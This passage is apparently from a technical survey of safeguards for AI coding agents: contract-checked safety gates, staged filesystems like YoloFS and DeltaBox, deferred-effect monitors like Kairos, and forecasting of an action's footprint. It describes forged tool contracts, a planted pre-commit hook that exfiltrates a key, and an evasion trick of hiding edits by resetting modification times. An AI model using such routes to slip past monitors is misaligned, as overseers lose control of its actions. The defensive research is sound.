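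The same function can do a dry run, in which a piece of code called a handler intercepts the write and leaves the repository unchanged. Other effect-typed languages drop an intercepted operation from the function's type, so if a developer moved the write ahead of the approval, a check on the type during a dry run would miss the mistake. ETAS keeps a record of the request, so the reordered version still breaks the rule. The rule covers only the order of requests, so another line in the program has to check that the person said yes.

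This is much stricter than a list in a document, but it applies only to operations that pass through ETAS. If the underlying code for `Repo.read` also wrote a file, the compiler would have no record of the write. The type would describe the request correctly but not its actual effect, as Req(*a*) did for the changed test runner.

### When the contract is false

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) targets a safety gate that treats whatever its contracts contain as true. A contract describes what a tool needs, what it does and sometimes how risky it is. The gate works out the most efficient series of tool calls that will complete a task and shows the agent only the next tool. It hides a high-risk tool unless the tool is necessary and authorised.

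Suppose the task is to summarise an email. The tool `send_email` doesn't help produce a summary, so the gate hides it, and an attacker gains nothing by relabelling it as low risk. But the attacker can also forge the contract so that `send_email` appears to need no preparation and to produce the summary in one step. The gate then selects it as the shortest route. This attack worked on all eight high-risk tools in the test. The test used a simulated agent that obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the tool.

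ContractGuard defends the gate with three checks. It rejects changes that lack a trusted signature, compares each contract with a trusted reference copy, and compares each tool's output with its declared effects. Iyer and Suresh Babu modelled 256 combinations of forgeries for each tool and found no successful attack when all three checks were in place, but attacks still succeeded without the check on outputs.

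That last check drops undeclared effects from the agent's recorded state, which in the test is a list of facts such as "transfer authorised". If a tool adds an authorisation it didn't declare, ContractGuard removes it, and the dangerous tool that needed the authorisation stays hidden. This protects the next step, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent, and the test doesn't model irreversible effects. The defence also assumes that the reference copy is correct.

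Contracts are often wrong even when nobody is attacking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks used to test agents. It turned each tool's documentation into a contract that a program could check, compared the contract with what the tool did, and confirmed seven defects.

One tool that adds data to a customer's phone plan is documented as requiring an active line, but someone had disabled that check in the code. A test call added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and created an $80 bill. In MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records, the agent gets a message that its update "executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper describes this as a deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The benchmark grades the agent partly on that message. A monitor that relied on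 the message would also record updates that never happened.

The researchers already knew or suspected that some of the 34 tools were faulty, so the total can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. For AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, they eventually covered all 25 tools that change something, and at least 5 differed from their documentation. These are simplified research tools, and commercial ones could be better or worse.

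Testing a contract is also harder than writing it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects, their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the contract covered the defect, but none of the test calls triggered it.

### Narrowing a grant without widening it

Critics of fixed policies reply that any single policy will be too loose for some tasks and too tight for others, and the reports of misbehaving agents support them.

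A declaration can help with the loose policy if it can only narrow what the owner permits. Suppose that for the logging upgrade, the owner lets the agent edit anything in the project folder and download from the company's package server, but not read credentials. The agent declares that it will edit three files and download from the server. The monitor then allows only what the owner has permitted and the agent has declared, so the rest of the project is off limits for this task.

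When the agent finds that it also has to edit `audit.py`, it can add the file to its declaration, because the grant already covers it. Adding the access token would achieve nothing, because the grant doesn't cover credentials and only the owner can change the grant.

How much protection this gives depends on who approves the additions. If the agent can add items by itself, a hijacked agent can keep adding them until it has the full grant again, though it leaves a record of each addition. The narrower limit still stops an honest agent from accidentally accessing files outside its task, but stopping a hijacked agent requires someone else to approve the additions.

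If the owner's grant is too narrow for the task, a declaration doesn't widen it. When the package server requires the access token, the upgrade can't go ahead until the owner allows the agent to use it. But if the agent declares up front that it needs the token, the owner can decide before the agent has edited anything, instead of finding the project half upgraded.

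## Running the action on a copy and reviewing the difference

An agent that works on a copy can abandon the logging upgrade halfway without leaving the real project half upgraded. When it stops, software compares the copy with the original and lists every difference in what engineers call a diff. The user then accepts the changes or discards the copy. On this view, nobody has to predict what an action will change, because the user can inspect the actual changes before they take effect. Unlike a rehearsal on database clones, this approach lets the agent choose each step as it goes.

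### Copying only what changes

Copy-on-write avoids most of the time and disk space needed to copy every file an agent might touch. The agent reads the original files, and when it first writes to one, the system copies that file and applies the edit to the copy.

Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes how OverlayFS, a part of Linux, does this with layers. The lower layer holds the original files, which stay unchanged. The upper layer starts empty and collects the changes. Programs work in a merged view of the two, where a file in the upper layer hides any file of the same name in the lower one.

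Suppose a project has three files, and the agent edits `app.py`, reads `notes.txt` and deletes `old.log`. OverlayFS copies `app.py` to the upper layer when the agent opens it for writing. It can't remove `old.log` from the lower layer, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer to hide the file from the merged view.

| File | Lower layer | Upper layer | Merged view |
|---|---|---|---|
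| `app.py` | Original version | Edited version | Edited version |
| `notes.txt` | Original version | Nothing | Original version |
| `old.log` | Original version | Whiteout | Nothing |

To accept this work, software copies the edited `app.py` over the original and deletes the real `old.log`. To reject it, the software only has to empty the upper layer. The upper layer also serves as an approximate list of what changed, so the software doesn't have to search the whole project for differences. It can include unchanged files, because opening a file for writing puts a copy there even if the program then changes nothing. The upper layer does not record that the agent read `notes.txt`.

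### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS because existing tools suited agents poorly. Git, which programmers use to keep old versions of their code, covers only files inside a repository and skips any that the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. OverlayFS covers more files, but it copies a file's entire contents even when a program only renames it. It also records the effects of all commands in a single upper layer, so undoing one command means undoing all of them.

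YoloFS sits between the agent and the whole disk. It stores changed contents in one place and keeps a separate map of which contents belong at which path, so a rename changes the map without copying any contents. It records each change to the map in a journal. When the agent has finished, YoloFS replays the journal, compares the result with the real disk and shows the user which files the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted. The user can commit the changes to the real disk, discard them or leave them staged for later, but the agent can't commit or discard anything.

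By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command writes to a file already staged, YoloFS saves a new version and keeps the old one. It shows the agent what each command changed, and an agent that finds an unexpected deletion can return to the snapshot from before the deletion, keeping its earlier work. Going back adds another entry to the journal without erasing the abandoned part, so the user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can return to the abandoned state if going back was a mistake.

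Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS has to control some accesses before they happen. The user can allow or deny access to a path, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask first, either about every access or only about writes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies.

By default, YoloFS requires the user's approval before a program reads from the home directory. If a malicious package tries to read the user's SSH key during `cargo build`, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can refuse once or set a rule for future requests. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The agent cannot answer the request or change the rules.

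Asking the user for permission when an agent tries to open a file partly solves the problem of setting limits for a task nobody can fully foresee, since the user can decide as the need arises. The request is also accurate, because it comes from a real attempt and not from a forecast. But it shows the user one access at a time, without the plan behind it.

### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code it has packaged. In some tasks, the agent could find the damage by reading one short script. In others, several scripts called one another, or the command was a compiled program with no source code to read. The researchers ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and didn't prompt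 it to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. Codex asked for approval in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its requests showed the command but not the damage it would do.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In one of them, a tool that checks code for errors deleted two files. The agent judged this unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot, although it had no source code to consult. The model was the same in both conditions, so the result supports showing agents the effects of their commands.

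The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks because it looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal. In another, an installer overwrote the project's settings with production defaults, and in the third, a tool for fixing configuration files reset two of them. All these changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but no person reviewed the results in this test, so it is unknown how many users would have. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is easier to notice in a small project.

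A second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts ordinary work. It used 112 tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some of these operations were outside the project folder.

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

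YoloFS never interrupted a task that stayed inside the project, while Claude Code alone interrupted such tasks 0.8 times per task. Overall, Codex interrupted as often as YoloFS, because it interrupts only when a command needs to leave its sandbox. These figures count only requests that held up the agent, so they leave out the final review that YoloFS users are expected to do. Users would have to catch the deleted source folder during that review.

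YoloFS slows work only slightly. Zhong and colleagues found that its file reads and writes ran within 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a realistic job where a developer edits and repeatedly rebuilds the Linux kernel, YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

The real project may change while the agent is working on its copy. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), which is unrelated to the Aegis library, therefore compares three versions of each file: the one the agent started from, the agent's version and the user's current one. If the agent and the user have edited the same lines, the commit stops. Edits to different lines can also break a program when combined, so Aegis OS can run tests on the merged result before committing it. Zhao planted 10 conflicts of each kind, and Aegis OS caught them all.

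### Restoring running programs

Programs also keep data in memory, so if a system restores an agent's files but leaves its programs running, they may rely on files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that saves and restores files and memory together. They built it mainly for agents that explore many possible solutions and keep backtracking, and for training runs that start many copies of an agent at once. The sandbox has no step in which a person reviews the changes.

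DeltaBox saves files by freezing the current upper layer and putting a new one on top. To go back, it switches to an older stack of layers. To save a program's memory, it keeps a paused duplicate of the program, from which it can start a new one. The duplicate and the new program share memory until one changes it, which is copy-on-write again. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model to reply, so the agent loses no time.

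Dong and colleagues compared it with other systems on recorded attempts to repair software. E2B and CubeSandbox save the state of an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, hidden by the wait for the model | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

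Restoring the files from a plain copy and rerunning the earlier commands took about 14 seconds. With DeltaBox, saving and restoring made up 1% to 2% of the total running time, compared with 39% to 51% for the other systems tested. DeltaBox is fast enough for a harness to take a snapshot after every action.

Faster snapshots don't extend what a system can undo, however. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox rolls back only what is inside the sandbox. Even there, it doesn't save files outside the task's repository. After a rollback, the agent can repeat a harmless request such as a package download, but undoing a write to a remote database requires cooperation from outside the sandbox. The database might support transactions, which are groups of changes it can cancel as a whole. Alternatively, the system might delay the write until it is certain, or a second action might compensate for the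 first.

### Holding outgoing effects

*Kairos* takes the second route and delays effects at the agent's boundary. The owner writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive it. The monitor applies this policy to each file change or outgoing request, then releases it, refuses it or defers the decision. While a decision is pending, the agent continues on a staged copy and receives a stand-in for any reply it would have received. A person or a second language model then makes the decision, with access to a record of what has happened in the meantime.

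The delay helps when evidence of an attack appears only later. Suppose an agent setting up a repository finds a web guide with instructions to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it records a new version. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos stages the hook and lets the agent carry on. When the agent next commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the request, and the reviewer, who now has evidence of what the hook does, discards the hook.

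Tests of Kairos used AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on agents, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the reviewer. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without protection and in 2.7% with Kairos. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos, but only 42.7% when the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. Attacks succeeded about as rarely under this stricter setting, so deferring decisions roughly doubled the share of tasks completed without measurably reducing security.

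AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so the researchers had to translate tool calls into the file and network events that Kairos would normally monitor. The success rates don't measure how well Kairos interprets real events, which carry less information about their purpose than the translated ones. In a separate test, the real mechanism added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each request.

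Holding effects also becomes harder as a task goes on, because later steps may depend on effects that are still being held. On a set of open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate when they had to continue past one held effect and 62% when there were two or more.

YoloFS couldn't have staged the PocketOS deletion, because the volume was on Railway's machines. A monitor like Kairos could have held the request before it left, but the reviewer would have had to work out that a string beginning `3d2c42fb` identified a production volume.

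### What a diff leaves out

Reading a file doesn't change it, so a leaked secret doesn't appear in a diff. YoloFS can stop a program from reading a secret if the user has set a rule for that path or if YoloFS asks about it by default. It doesn't ask about files inside the project, so if the PocketOS token was in the project folder, the agent could have read it without interruption.

Some changes do their damage later. A diff would show the new pre-commit hook as a few lines of text, but if the user accepted them, the script would run on the real machine at the next commit. Zhao therefore has Aegis OS apply extra checks when an agent tries to commit changes to hooks, build scripts and similar files. A diff also leaves out anything that breaks without being edited, such as the sales reports that relied on a dropped index.

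The comparison can miss changes. To save time, Aegis OS skips a file if its size and modification time haven't changed since the agent started. As Zhao points out, an agent could hide an edit by keeping the file the same size and resetting its modification time. Aegis OS wouldn't commit that edit either, so it would never reach the real project. If a system instead let the agent edit the original and compared files afterwards, the hidden edit would remain in the project.

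The benchmarks AppWorld and WorkArena grade agents automatically by inspecting the data stored after a run, and both show how easily such a check can overlook an unrequested change. Abrich took correct runs, added an unrequested change to each and checked separately that the change had gone through.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, built from 16 templates with three variants each. The repeat added nothing in 11 templates and created a duplicate in the other five. AppWorld's tests rejected the duplicate in three of those five templates and accepted it in two, the payment request for a shared dinner and a task in which the same song was queued twice. As a result, six runs with a confirmed duplicate passed. Adding a rule to each template about how many new records to expect caught all six without rejecting any correct run.

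WorkArena's tasks involve filling in forms in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage IT work. WorkArena's checker inspects the fields the task names and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any others. The script records these changes in the page, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record. When Abrich filled in one extra field and ran the checker after submission, all 36 valid runs passed.

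Checking after every field caught more of these changes, but not all. It caught every extra field that Abrich filled in first, and the drop-down menus filled in last, but it passed all 8 runs in which the last entry was an extra text field or a link to another record. This is probably because a browser reports a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, and here the cursor left when Abrich clicked to submit the form.

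Both checkers were much better at detecting missing or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. Abrich designed the changes after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how common they are. Agents do make the payment mistake unprompted. In AppWorld's own recordings, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same request again, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed AppWorld's tests, at least some of them for other reasons.

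The duplicate request and the extra field were both in the stored data, so a full comparison with the expected result would have found them. Abrich suggests replacing separate rules for each task with such a comparison. It would have to allow for details that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and for tasks with more than one correct outcome. Someone would also have to supply the expected result.

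### What a declaration adds to a diff

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares staged changes with a list approved beforehand. In the paper's example, a company's software approves one change, marking an invoice as paid. The agent sends the right command and the database reports success, but a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction and records every write, including those made by triggers. It finds the unapproved notification and cancels both writes, so the invoice is not marked as paid.

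Checking the command's text would have missed this. In one test, a rule that examined database commands rejected all 9 runs with a visible extra write. It accepted all 27 runs in which a trigger caused the error, while EffectMatch rejected them all.

Zhang and colleagues also tested EffectMatch on 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They planted errors such as missing writes and altered values, and 39 combinations of task and error led to a wrong result. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions and accepted every correct run. A simpler system, which cancelled changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted every wrong result. EffectMatch also accepted repeated calls that made no difference to the outcome, including some that the simpler system blocked.

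The researchers wrote the approved results by hand, using the request, the starting data and the company's rules. This is feasible for an invoice but much harder for a software upgrade, where the correct result isn't known in advance. They also require the approval to come from the user or the application, because an agent's approval of its own action wouldn't be an independent check.

An agent's declaration can't replace an approval for this reason, but it can make a diff easier to review. Nobody will read a list of 100,000 files from a kernel build. Suppose the logging upgrade changed 99 files, and the agent had declared all of them except `audit.py` and `test_audit.py`. A monitor could put those two at the top of the diff so the developer sees them first. The developer should still look through the other 97, but can do so more quickly.

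The three tasks in which the agent accepted the damage suggest how much this would help, though nobody has run them with declarations. Before running the deployment script, an agent would probably have declared that it would copy the source code, and not that it would delete the original, so the deletion would have stood out as an undeclared effect. But an agent about to run a tool that fixes configuration files would probably have declared changes to those files, so the harmful reset would have matched the declaration.

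A reviewer can also see a declaration before an effect that no system can stage, such as reading a token. Zhang and colleagues use their approved list in a similar way for remote services. Where EffectMatch controls the only route to a service, it builds the request from the approved list, so the agent can't add anything. Afterwards it checks what the service recorded, but it can't undo a mistake. If a payment request goes out and the reply is lost, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and blocks any automatic retry, because a retry might pay the invoice twice.

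## Can anyone predict an action's footprint?

A reviewer who has to approve a payment or the use of a token in advance needs the agent's declaration to be roughly right, but some parts of a footprint are much harder to foresee than others. In the logging upgrade, the agent has to work out which files it will edit, including `audit.py`, and what its commands will touch, such as an access token that the package manager reads. The hardest part to foresee is what will break elsewhere, as the online shop's sales reports did. The logging upgrade might break a billing report in another repository that still relies on the old log format.

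### How well developers predict their own changes

Software engineers call this kind of forecasting change impact analysis and have studied it since the 1970s. Jönsson and Lindvall's *Impact Analysis* describes the usual procedure. An engineer lists the items that obviously have to change, then follows the dependencies from those items to others that may also have to change. The result is the estimated impact set. The actual impact set contains the items the change affected, so nobody knows it until the work is finished.

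*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) compared the two sets in a four-year case study of a project at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. As part of their normal work, the developers listed the classes (self-contained units of code) they expected each new requirement to change. The project used these lists to estimate costs and decide which requirements to accept. Jönsson and Lindvall give the counts for a system of 136 classes. The names for the two kinds of error come from a university lecture, *Lecture 4. Impact Analysis (Ch. 6)*.

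| Term in change impact analysis | Closest footprint term | Classes at Ericsson |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated impact set | Declared footprint | 30 |
| Actual impact set | Actual footprint | 94 |
| Discovered impact set | Undeclared effects | 64 |
| False positive impact set | Unused declarations | 0 |

All 30 classes the developers named changed, but so did 64 others, so precision was 100% and recall only 32%. Precision was perfect partly because the results for all the requirements were combined. Fairly often, a class that developers had listed under one requirement changed because of a different one. If an agent declared its footprint task by task, such a match would not count as a correct prediction. For single requirements, between one and seven times as many classes changed as the developers had predicted.

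According to Lindvall and Sandahl, the developers also didn't know how well they predicted change. They could trust what was on their lists, but they didn't realise how much was missing.

Jönsson and Lindvall explain that such forecasts tend to describe the least work a change could require. They recommend making a second, conservative estimate that covers everything the change might affect. But conservative estimates include so much of the system that developers often don't believe them. An agent could likewise declare one list of files it expects to edit and another of files it might edit. A monitor could then treat an edit to a file on the second list as less surprising than an edit to a file on neither list.

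Experience doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2002) reports interviews with 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company, each about one task. Before the maintainers began designing a solution, the researchers asked them whether they knew how to solve the task. The researchers counted "yes" as a forecast of no major unexpected problems, and "maybe" or "no" as a forecast of such problems. After the task was finished, they asked whether any had come up. Common problems included unexpected ripple effects, where a change in one place forces changes in others.

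The maintainers were right 31 times, too optimistic 10 times and too pessimistic 13 times. Major problems came up in 10 of the 33 tasks they felt sure about (30%) and in 8 of the 21 they felt unsure about (38%), so their confidence was a poor predictor of major problems. The most experienced maintainers did no better than the rest, though a sample of 54 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Maintainers who knew the particular application well ran into fewer problems, but they were no better at predicting them.

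The maintainers' forecasts contained 23 errors. A simple rule of forecasting trouble for any task of 75 or more lines of code produced 19, but it had an advantage because it used the task's final size, which nobody knew in advance. Always forecasting no trouble would have produced only 18 errors, but it would have missed every problem.

These maintainers were predicting trouble rather than naming files, so the study is only indirect evidence about footprints. Its explanation of why people don't improve is more useful. Jørgensen and Sjøberg blame poor feedback, since the maintainers found out whether a task had gone badly but not why their forecast was wrong. In early results from follow-up studies, most developers didn't improve even when they were told immediately how accurate each forecast was. Other professionals also thought confident forecasters knew more, even when the less confident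 forecasts were clearly more accurate.

### Which files an agent will edit

Researchers usually score this kind of forecast with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect list and 0 for a list with no correct items. The logging upgrade, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 50%, has an F1 of 0.60. The Ericsson developers' list scores about 0.48.

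*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 105 reported issues from three open-source Python projects. Fixing each issue had required changes to several files, and the agents had to name those files without editing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.199 when it couldn't see the project's files and 0.695 when it could explore them over many turns. Codex, running a larger model, scored 0.751. Extra structure, such as specialist agents for different parts of the project, did not measurably improve the scores.

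An agent should therefore read the relevant code before it declares which files it will edit. A declaration based on the user's request alone would be little better than a guess. But reading is also part of the footprint, and the PocketOS agent found its token while searching files. A harness could require two declarations, one before the agent reads anything and another before its first edit. It could also let the agent explore freely but block access to credentials while it explores.

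All the methods missed most of the documentation and new files in the fixes. An agent can't easily name a file that doesn't exist yet, so a declaration might have to allow entries such as "one new test in the `tests` folder".

Fattha and colleagues scored the lists against human developers' fixes. An issue can often be fixed in more than one way, so an agent could lose points for naming files that its own solution would have changed. An agent might therefore predict its own edits better than these scores indicate.

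Some edits are also easier to foresee than others. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) separates the changes that directly fix a reported bug, called seeds, from the changes that the seeds make necessary. In the logging upgrade, the edit to `pyproject.toml` is a seed that makes the edit to `audit.py` necessary.

The researchers labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code from 22 Java projects in this way, then asked a forecasting system to predict the consequences from the bug report and the seeds. The system analyses the code without running it to find everything connected to the seeds. A language model then removes items from that list and adds others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a single prompt, the F1 was 0.224. Splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it to 0.291.

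An earlier study from the same group, *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), used simple prompts without that first analysis. GPT-5's median F1 was 0, so in at least half the cases it didn't correctly name any of the affected code. Showing it the exact text of the seed changes helped only slightly. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Fattha and colleagues, because naming an individual function is harder than naming a file. Still, users most need a declaration to tell them the consequences, since the request itself often makes the seeds obvious.

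Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would ask a leading agent to list the files it will touch, let it do the job, and compare the list with an independent record. EPISTEME compared effects with broad labels such as `collect-info`, and the Aegis trial set every declaration to zero. Zhang and colleagues compared lists with recorded results, but they had prepared the lists themselves. The direct test would be fairly easy to run, because coding benchmarks already run agents in containers where software can record every file access. However, agents sometimes depart from their stated plans, so a low score could reflect a change of plan instead of a poor forecast.

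### What a command will touch

For a tool with a narrow, fixed job, the agent doesn't have to predict the footprint. Kovalenko and Redchych gave each simulated tool in their training environment a read footprint and a write footprint, which are patterns describing the data a call will read or change. The write footprint of a tool that deletes a calendar event could be the event whose identifier appears in the call. A harness can fill in these patterns and list the data without the agent's help. Kovalenko and Redchych consider the labels easy to write. The language model doesn't see them by default. The list is reliable only if the tool's author described the tool correctly, and people who write agent skills often leave out capabilities.

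Shell commands are harder to predict because they can do almost anything. *NaSh* (2025) presents a design for a shell in which users describe what they want and a language model writes the commands. The design uses libraries of annotations that describe common commands, including their options, inputs and outputs. With an annotation for `cp`, which copies files, software can work out that `cp a.txt b.txt` reads the first file and writes the second. *NaSh* combines these annotations with symbolic execution, which follows a script's possible paths using placeholders instead of real values. But a script the agent has just written has no annotation, and neither does a compiled program from an unfamiliar package.

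A command's text is an unreliable guide even to whether the command will change any file. *Before the First Edit* (2026) examined a method that counts file-changing commands by searching for fixed strings. In 473 of 10,240 recorded runs (4.6%), a command that contained none of those strings reported success and named a file that ended up modified. Many of these commands used ordinary ways of changing files, such as `cp`, `mv` or a line of Python. Some may have changed nothing, so 4.6% is not a measured error rate.

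Running the command somewhere harmless first is more dependable. *NaSh* runs every command in a sandbox and summarizes for the user which files the command added, deleted or modified. Stellar's simulator produces its list of ledger entries in a similar way. The agent can then declare what the trial run did, though this means running the command twice. The result can go out of date, as Stellar's can, and a trial won't show what a remote server would have done with a request that the sandbox blocked.

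### What will break elsewhere

The number of edited files is a poor guide to the damage a change can do. Jönsson and Lindvall mention that, as of 1983, some of the world's most expensive programming errors had each come from changing a single digit in a previously correct program.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained language models to predict such breakage before a change takes effect. They call the set of affected components the blast set. A component can be a service, a library, a database or a whole repository. If an agent takes action *a* when the system is in state *s*, then

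*B*(*s*, *a*) = {*v* ∈ *V* : *x*′(*v*) ≠ *x*(*v*)}

where *V* is the set of all components, *x*(*v*) is the condition of component *v* before the action, either "ok" or "broken", and *x*′(*v*) is its condition afterwards. The set includes components the agent never edited. It leaves out edited components that still work. Strictly, it also includes any component that the action repairs.

The standard way to estimate this set is to extract a dependency graph from the code and mark everything with a path to the changed item. Suppose a customer service renames the `email` field in both its database and its API. Billing and shipping call this API, so the analysis marks both. But shipping never uses the email address, so it keeps working. Marketing breaks because it reads the field directly from the database, and the graph lacks that link. The analysis predicted billing and shipping, but the real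 blast set is billing and marketing, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

To gather training data, Su and colleagues generated small software systems, each with four to seven services, a shared library and often databases. For each record, a program restored the system to a healthy state, applied one change, such as renaming a field or moving a web address, and recorded which other components broke. The change had to pass its own repository's tests, so a coding agent checking its own work would have seen nothing wrong. By restoring the same state and trying different changes, they could compare the consequences of each.

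In these generated systems, breakage follows rules the researchers wrote. For instance, renaming a field breaks every service that reads it, and any break has a 40% chance of spreading one step further. The researchers also used real open-source libraries and packages that depend on them. There, a break is a failure in another project's tests.

The language model received the change and a text description of the nearby dependencies. It first learned the answer format from examples, then was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the F1 of its predicted blast set. When data was scarce, it mattered which changes were used for training. With 100 records chosen at random, the F1 was 0.399, worse than the dependency graph alone. It rose to 0.529 when the researchers favoured unfamiliar types of change and cases where the models were uncertain or disagreed with the graph.

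| Test on systems not used in training | Dependency graph | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated systems, all changes | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Generated systems, hidden couplings | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Real libraries, hidden couplings | 0.137 | 0.198 |

A hidden coupling is a dependency missing from the graph, like marketing's use of the database. The trained model found more of the resulting failures than the graph did, but it missed most of them in real libraries. The graph alone was more accurate for the dependencies it contained.

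On generated systems, a simple statistical model that used the type of change and each component's position in the graph scored higher than the language models, perhaps because the breakage followed fairly regular rules. So the overall gain on these systems also doesn't show that the task needs a language model.

No amount of training can remove all the error if the graph is the only information available. Imagine a second company with the same graph, where shipping does use the email address. The same change breaks shipping there but not at the first company, yet a forecaster that has only the graph must give the same answer for both. If shipping breaks in half of all such systems, the best possible forecast is a probability of 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. In general, the lowest possible error for a component that breaks in a share *p* of identical-looking cases is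 *p*(1 − *p*). Su and colleagues add this up over all components:

E[error] ≥ E[Var(*B* | *G*, *a*)]

where *G* is the extracted graph and the right-hand side is the variation in blast sets that remains once the graph and the action are known. In the generated systems, 34.8% of the broken components could be reached only through links missing from the graph. The researchers had removed those links on purpose, at rates meant to imitate the failures of real extraction tools.

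This limit comes from the information available to the agent, so a larger model would face it too. An agent that can read the shipping service's code can check whether the service uses the email address, and an agent that can run the service's tests can find out directly. Neither is possible when another company owns the service.

The models were also very small. The one that scored 0.571 had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and those in a separate experiment had 3 billion. These scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

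In that separate experiment, an agent listed the components that a change might break and then chose which to update beforehand. Training on recorded consequences raised the share of affected components on its list from 28% to 50% in real libraries, and from 44% to 59% in generated systems. Fewer components broke as a result. A monitor that compares declared and actual footprints would collect similar records, though it would also need other components' test results to record what broke.

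Forecasting is only worthwhile if checking takes a lot of resources. In one comparison, each plan started with a score of 1 and lost 0.25 for every service left broken, with small deductions for updates and checks. Plans based on the model's forecasts averaged 0.757, and those based on the dependency graph averaged 0.685. Checking every dependent component scored 0.826 with a deduction of 0.01 per check, and 0.780 with a deduction of 0.02.

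### Letting a simulator make the forecast

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in applications made up of many small services. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. A simulator, rather than the language model, then estimates the damage each repair would do, using simplified stand-ins for the services and the last five minutes of real measurements.

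GuardedAct calls its estimate the blast radius:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service within three steps of the repaired one in the dependency graph. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The term *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the simulated period, 60 seconds by default, in which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points.

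Suppose a proposed restart could affect three services.

| Service | Weight | Time degraded | *p* | Weight × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home timeline | 0.8 | 30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| User timeline | 0.5 | 12 seconds | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Media | 0.2 | 0 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The blast radius is 0.50. GuardedAct then combines it with a score *r* for how easily someone could undo that type of repair:

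*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) · (1 − *r*(*a*))

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. If the result is at least 0.6, the default threshold, GuardedAct carries out the repair; otherwise it asks a person. A restart has an *r* of 0.10. If it also has the largest blast radius, its result is 1 − 1 × 0.90 = 0.10, so GuardedAct asks a person. If a configuration rollback has an *r* of 0.90 and a blast radius of 0.20, which is 0.4 times *B*max in this example, its result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.96, so GuardedAct runs it.

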